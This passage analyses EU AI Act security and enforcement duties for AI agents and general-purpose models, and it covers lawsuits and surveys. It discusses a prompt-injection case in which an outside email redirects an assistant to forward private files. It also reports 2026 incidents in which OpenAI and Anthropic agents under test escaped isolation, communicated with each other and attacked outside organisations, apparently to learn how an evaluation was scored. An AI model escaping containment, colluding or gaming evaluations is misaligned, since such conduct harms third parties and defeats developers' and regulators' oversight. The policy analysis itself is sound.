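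A provider could address this by assessing a fixed list of tools and functions and blocking any others until somebody has tested them. The joint guidance recommends such a list, with regular checks of the approved versions. Restricting the agent this way makes it less flexible but gives Article 15 a definite system to apply to.

### Who is responsible for the forwarded files?

Four parties could have prevented or limited the leak in the email example. The last column shows what the AI Act requires of each, assuming the assistant is not high-risk.

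| Party | What it controls | What it should do | Duty under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | How readily the model follows hidden instructions | Train and test the model against them, and share the results | Explain the model's capabilities and limitations to builders; further duties if the model has systemic risk |
| Agent builder | What the model reads and which requests the software carries out | Separate outside email from private files, and build in approval and logs | No security duty under Article 15 |
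| Deployer (the manager's company) | Accounts, folders and settings | Grant narrow access, switch approval on and watch the logs | No security duty under Article 26 |
| Tool operators (the mail and file services) | The permissions they offer and the records they keep | Offer narrow permissions and announce new functions | None for their role as tool operators |

The builder should carry most of the responsibility for this attack, because every request passes through its software. Only the builder can see that the search for private files came directly after a stranger's email. The model developer can reduce the number of successful attacks but doesn't know which files are private. The file service receives a valid request from an authorised account and has little reason to refuse it.

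If the assistant were high-risk, the builder would have to comply with Article 15 and sign agreements with the suppliers of its tools, but the deployer's duties would still be light. Gardhouse and colleagues find this concerning because the deployer chooses an agent's tools, permissions and environment, and may have more control over its behaviour than anyone else.

EU data protection law and the Cyber Resilience Act may cover part of the ordinary case, but neither settles how the four parties should divide the work on an agent.

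No one has been made responsible for the combination of tools an agent uses. Reading email and searching files may each be safe alone but become dangerous when connected to a model that can also send messages. The company may have switched on each connection separately, and if the assistant is not high-risk, the AI Act does not require anyone to assess them together. NIST lists a related open question, which is how to judge the sensitivity of data that an agent has gathered from several sources. The most practical answer is to make the builder responsible for every combination its product allows by default, and the deployer responsible for any tool it adds.

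It is also unclear who is responsible when tool operators change their services. Suppose the manager must approve every email with an attachment, and the file service then introduces sharing by web link. A hijacked assistant could email a link without triggering the approval. The joint guidance addresses developers, vendors and operators of agents, and leaves it to them to check outside components. It has no separate section for companies that provide the ordinary services agents use. These companies could at least announce new functions in advance and keep them switched off for agents until a customer enables them.

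Finally, it may be impossible to prove who acted. If the assistant works through the manager's account, the mail service's records show only that she sent the files. NIST asks in its concept paper how to handle authority that an agent exercises on a person's behalf, and how to link the agent's identity to that person's. Until there is a standard answer, the company can give the assistant its own account and record whose request started each task. The records would then show that the assistant sent the files while carrying out her request for a summary, and investigators could look for the message that redirected the assistant.

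## Are the requirements enforced, and do companies meet them?

Nobody can yet say whether high-risk AI systems, such as tumour detectors and recruitment tools, comply with Article 15 of the AI Act. The article does not apply until December 2027, and no authority has checked such systems against it. The EU's enforcement record on AI security therefore concerns general-purpose models. It covers four months, and so far the EU has only asked questions.

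### The AI Office's first questions

Providers of general-purpose models have had duties under the Act since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Companies whose models pose systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55, which contains the security duty.

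Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, described the questions in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked how developers protect their models and buildings, and above all how they prevent people or AI from stealing a model. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety advice from outsiders, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Virkkunen did not name the recipients, but said some providers received no request because the Commission was already in close contact with them.

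In the autumn, the AI Office turned to incidents from the summer, when AI agents under test at OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other organisations' systems. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, relays a report that the Office sent both companies formal requests after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

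Bloomberg reported that the European Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open in December or January (cited in Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

### From a question to a fine

The Commission has several powers beyond asking questions, and it can use most of them without opening a formal case.

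| Power | What it allows | Used against OpenAI or Anthropic by 6 December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information | Demand documents and answers | Yes |
| Evaluation | Test the model, with access to its weights if necessary | No |
| Interim measures | Keep a model off the market in an emergency | No |
| Formal proceedings | Build a case that can end in a fine | Reportedly in preparation |
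| Fine | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | No |

A company that ignores a request also risks a fine, though Euractiv explains that the Commission would first send a second request.

The power to evaluate models could matter more than the fines. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets evaluators demand access to source code, weights and the computers that run the model. They can ask for everything the company's own employees can use, and more. The Commission can also make the company switch off any logging of what the evaluators do, so that the company can't see the test questions and train its next model to pass them.

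This access creates its own security risk, because a thief could steal the weights from an evaluator who kept a copy on a poorly protected computer. The Commission must therefore assess outside experts' security arrangements before appointing them. Running the tests on the developer's machines would be safer still.

Interim measures are the fastest of these powers. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage, the Commission can block a model's release based on a preliminary finding that the company has broken the law. Fines take longer because the Commission must first send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply, and the company can ask to see the evidence. A fine for either company is therefore unlikely before 2027. The Commission can impose one up to five years after the conduct, under the rules reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations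 and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

### Can the AI Office check the answers?

The AI Office has only a few dozen people to examine the security of the world's leading AI companies, along with every other systemic risk. In June 2026, it had more than 140 staff, of whom over 40 worked in its AI safety unit, mostly with technical backgrounds, according to Virkkunen's answer to a member of the European Parliament, reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández). A month later, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the evaluation unit at 36.

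The European Commission has some help enforcing the AI Act. Its *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) mentions a scientific panel of 60 independent experts and a lead scientific adviser from the University of Oxford. The Commission can also hire outside experts to evaluate a model, but it must consider whether they have had a contract with any model provider in the previous 12 months. This is a sensible precaution, though many of the people who know how to test leading models learned by working with the companies that make them. The Commission can still hire them, because the rule does not automatically exclude anyone.

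In an open letter that Uuk summarises, several civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell warned that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. The signatories want the EU to be able to verify these claims, including those about computing power and test results. They also want the Commission to follow up its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market.

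Their concern is reasonable, but the law already gives the Commission the access it needs for much of this checking. The Commission still lacks the staff and experience to do it. The AI Office would learn more about the quality of companies' declarations from a first evaluation of one model, even a limited one, than from another round of questions.

Since August, employees have been able to report violations directly to the Office through a secure whistleblower tool, and companies that build on a model can complain to it about the model's developer through a separate channel. An employee may be the only person who can reveal that a company skipped a test or ignored an alarm. These channels matter because the scientific panel's members fear that many incidents go unreported, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises reporting by Euronews.

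### When the intruder is the developer's own system

On 11 July 2026, an autonomous AI system attacked Hugging Face's infrastructure. Ten days later, OpenAI announced that the attackers were its own models, which it had been evaluating for their ability to carry out cyberattacks. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, by Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, calls it the first publicly disclosed and verified case in which AI models broke into an uninvolved organisation's systems by themselves from start to finish.

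METR investigated the agents' behaviour in August 2026. It found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had communicated with each other, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to learn how OpenAI scored the evaluation. Anthropic then disclosed a similar case, in which its model Claude reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

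Most of the security duties in the AI Act and the Code of Practice protect a model from people who want to steal or tamper with it. The intrusion at Hugging Face came from the developer's own system, and the duty at issue was containment, which means keeping a model inside the environment where its developer is testing it.

Article 55 does not mention containment. Its cybersecurity duty covers protection "for the model", which is a poor fit for protecting people from the model. The duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks fits better, because those risks include loss of control. The Code lists isolation among its security measures. The AI Office also seems to treat containment as part of security, since Constantin reports that its security questions included whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

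In a technical report of 26 August, OpenAI described several signs, weeks before the attack, that its models were exploiting security flaws and breaking out of test environments. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI missed these signs or failed to act on them. A regulator would learn more by asking who reads the alerts and whether that person can stop a test than by asking only whether the company monitors its tests, a question OpenAI might have answered satisfactorily.

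This evidence comes from OpenAI's own report. OpenAI had no obvious reason to invent failures, so the evidence is stronger than most of what companies publish about themselves, but OpenAI may have left out other failures.

### Does the Act apply before a model is released?

Before the Commission can fine anyone over these incidents, it has to show that the AI Act covers them. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model or system goes on the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model similarly excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) presents the two cases as a test of whether the Act covers models that escape.

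Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, thinks the Act does not apply when an agent escapes during testing. In remarks relayed by Bot Mutiny, he argues that the Act clearly leaves out development and testing, and that its drafters never imagined such escapes. He considers it "a bit of a stretch" to say that an agent's escape means the company put it into service.

An anonymous Commission official agreed that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing. In the official's view, the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market, where Hugging Face has customers. The Commission compares the incident to a virus escaping from a laboratory. *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) describes the official's reading of the Act as based on effects.

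The comparison with a virus explains why such a rule would be sensible, but it does not show that the Act contains one. The exclusion in Article 2(8) depends on whether the model was on the market, not on whether the test harmed anyone. It does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but that phrase refers to planned trials of a system outside the laboratory, and OpenAI did not plan to test its agents on Hugging Face.

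A second argument is that the Act may cover models that companies use but never release, as Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, published in the legal publication Lawfare. She points out that, according to OpenAI's report, a research model available only inside the company had the largest confirmed role in the intrusion. AI companies also increasingly use their models to help develop new ones, so a powerful model can do a lot of work without ever going on sale.

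Recital 97 of the Act gives this argument some support. It says the duties should not apply to a model used for purely internal processes, as long as these are not essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. This implies that the duties can apply to other internal uses. If a company's unreleased model writes the code for a chatbot that millions of people use, the company will find it hard to call that work research. An agent taking part in an evaluation is a much weaker example, because evaluation is testing in the ordinary sense.

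The third argument is that the Code requires signatories to protect a model throughout its lifecycle, including training, and Recital 115 also refers to the entire lifecycle. But these texts may mean only that once a company releases a model, the Commission can examine how the company protected it earlier. They don't clearly cover a model the company never releases. A voluntary code also can't extend the Act to activities the Act excludes.

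On the text alone, Scannell has the stronger argument about a model under test that no customer could use. The Commission would have a better case if it started from the models that OpenAI and Anthropic already sell. Both companies must assess and mitigate the risks of those models, and a failure to contain one model is evidence about how they handle the others. Bloomberg's sources, whom Stanciuc cites, suggest the more direct approach of treating the incidents as failures of risk assessment during internal research, but the Commission would still have to show that the research exclusion does not apply.

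The date of the intrusion is another difficulty, because OpenAI's duties were in force in July but the Commission's power to fine it began three weeks after the attack. OpenAI could argue that a fine would punish it retroactively. The Commission could avoid much of this argument by focusing on weaknesses that remained after 2 August.

### Lawsuits and an inquiry in the United States

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* that the state considers the attack a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. No court has tested the claim yet. Like the European dispute, it concerns how far a developer must contain its models to protect strangers, but American authorities don't have to decide whether a model was on the European market.

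A legal nonprofit had already sued OpenAI in San Francisco, alleging that the intrusion broke California's computer crime law. Bot Mutiny notes that OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit". Computer crime laws have an advantage here because they protect a computer's owner whether the intruder was a product, a prototype or a person. But they generally punish people who act knowingly, and nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face. The nonprofit would probably have to show that OpenAI knew enough about the earlier escapes to be responsible for the next one, so the warning signs in the company's report could become important evidence.

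The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. In October, it sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, which are legally binding, for documents on safety incidents. Later that month, Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that the agency was using its power over unfair or deceptive practices. Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change how it designs its models.

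The FTC's legal authority does not specify required controls. A company may have deceived its customers if it promised to isolate its tests and didn't, but deception is harder to show without such a promise. The FTC can also argue that weak security is itself unfair, but it must then show substantial harm to consumers. Most victims of the summer's incidents were organisations that had no contract with the developer, so the incidents fit a consumer protection case less well than a data leak would.

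OpenAI has presented its response as a model of transparency, according to SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways*. It disclosed the previously unknown software flaw its agents had found, and it worked with Hugging Face afterwards. Both actions help other companies protect themselves, but they don't address the complaint that OpenAI should have stopped the agents earlier.

### What companies' own documents can show

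In *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice*, Stelling, Yang and colleagues compared the safety and security measures in a draft of the Code with what AI companies had published about their practices in 2025. They searched for passages that matched each measure and listed separately the measures with fewer than three matches.

Comparing a requirement with companies' public documents shows whether it would be new to the industry. If several companies already describe a measure publicly, a competitor can hardly claim that it is impossible. The comparison is much weaker evidence of compliance, because a company may describe a control that it applies to only some of its computers, or leave out excellent protections that it keeps secret.

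Company ratings have a similar limit. For its July 2025 AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute had outside experts grade seven AI companies on safety, using public documents and the companies' survey answers. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+. The grades cover everything from risk assessment to governance, so they don't show how well a company guards its weights. They are also more than a year old, and Anthropic has since had to disclose that its model attacked three organisations during tests. Rating security alone would require inspectors who can enter the building, check the list of people with access, and try to copy a file.

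A regulator can still use both kinds of evidence by comparing a company's published description of its controls with its confidential answers and asking for proof where they differ. It can start with the largest gaps, though a large gap does not always mean that the company lied, since it may have improved its controls after publishing.

### What deployers report

There is even less evidence about the organisations that use AI. AvePoint, which sells data security and management software, found in its third annual survey that 88% of organisations had experienced at least one security incident involving AI agents in the past year. One in five could not say whether employees were using unauthorised AI tools. SecureWorld reports that this share had nearly tripled in a year.

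The 88% figure is weak evidence of whether organisations comply. An organisation can follow every instruction and still have an incident, and one with no monitoring may report none because it never noticed any. The figure also depends on what respondents count as an incident and on who chose to answer. Suppose a firm surveys 1,000 organisations and 200 reply, of which 176 report an incident. The firm can truthfully publish 88%, but if none of the other 800 had an incident, the share for the whole group would be 17.6%. These numbers are invented, and AvePoint's respondents may be more typical than this. AvePoint also sells security products, so it benefits when customers think incidents are common.

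The answer about unauthorised tools is more credible, because organisations gain nothing by admitting ignorance. It is also more directly relevant to the rules, because a deployer can't restrict an agent's access, keep its logs or follow its provider's instructions if it doesn't know that its staff are using the agent.

Self-reported figures are most useful for showing change over time. If the same organisations answer the same question each year, some of their bias stays constant, so a large change in the answers probably reflects a real one. The figures are poor evidence of how many organisations meet a legal standard. Measuring that would require checking a few specific controls at randomly chosen deployers, such as whether an agent's account can open files it doesn't need.

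### What compliance is expected to cost

The official cost estimates date from April 2021, when the Commission proposed the AI Act. It expected the supplier of an average high-risk system, worth about €170,000, to spend €6,000 to €7,000 on meeting the requirements. Verification could cost another €3,000 to €7,500. Together, these costs equal 5% to 9% of the system's value. The Commission also expected users to spend €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight.

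These figures cover all the high-risk requirements, and the Commission gave no separate amount for robustness or cybersecurity. They also predate the widespread use of language models and the evidence that testers need adaptive attacks to learn much about a defence. A provider that hires skilled attackers for several weeks could spend the whole sum on that test. There is no comparable estimate for general-purpose models, because the 2021 proposal had no rules for them.

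The cost per system also leaves out the cost of the procedures a provider needs before it can sell its first system. A study for the Commission estimated that setting up a new quality management system costs €193,000 to €330,000. A manufacturer of medical devices already has such a system and can extend it, while a start-up with one recruitment tool may have to build one. The start-up would then pay more for compliance than its product is worth. This is a good reason to give small providers templates and shared testing facilities, but it doesn't justify letting them skip the tests.
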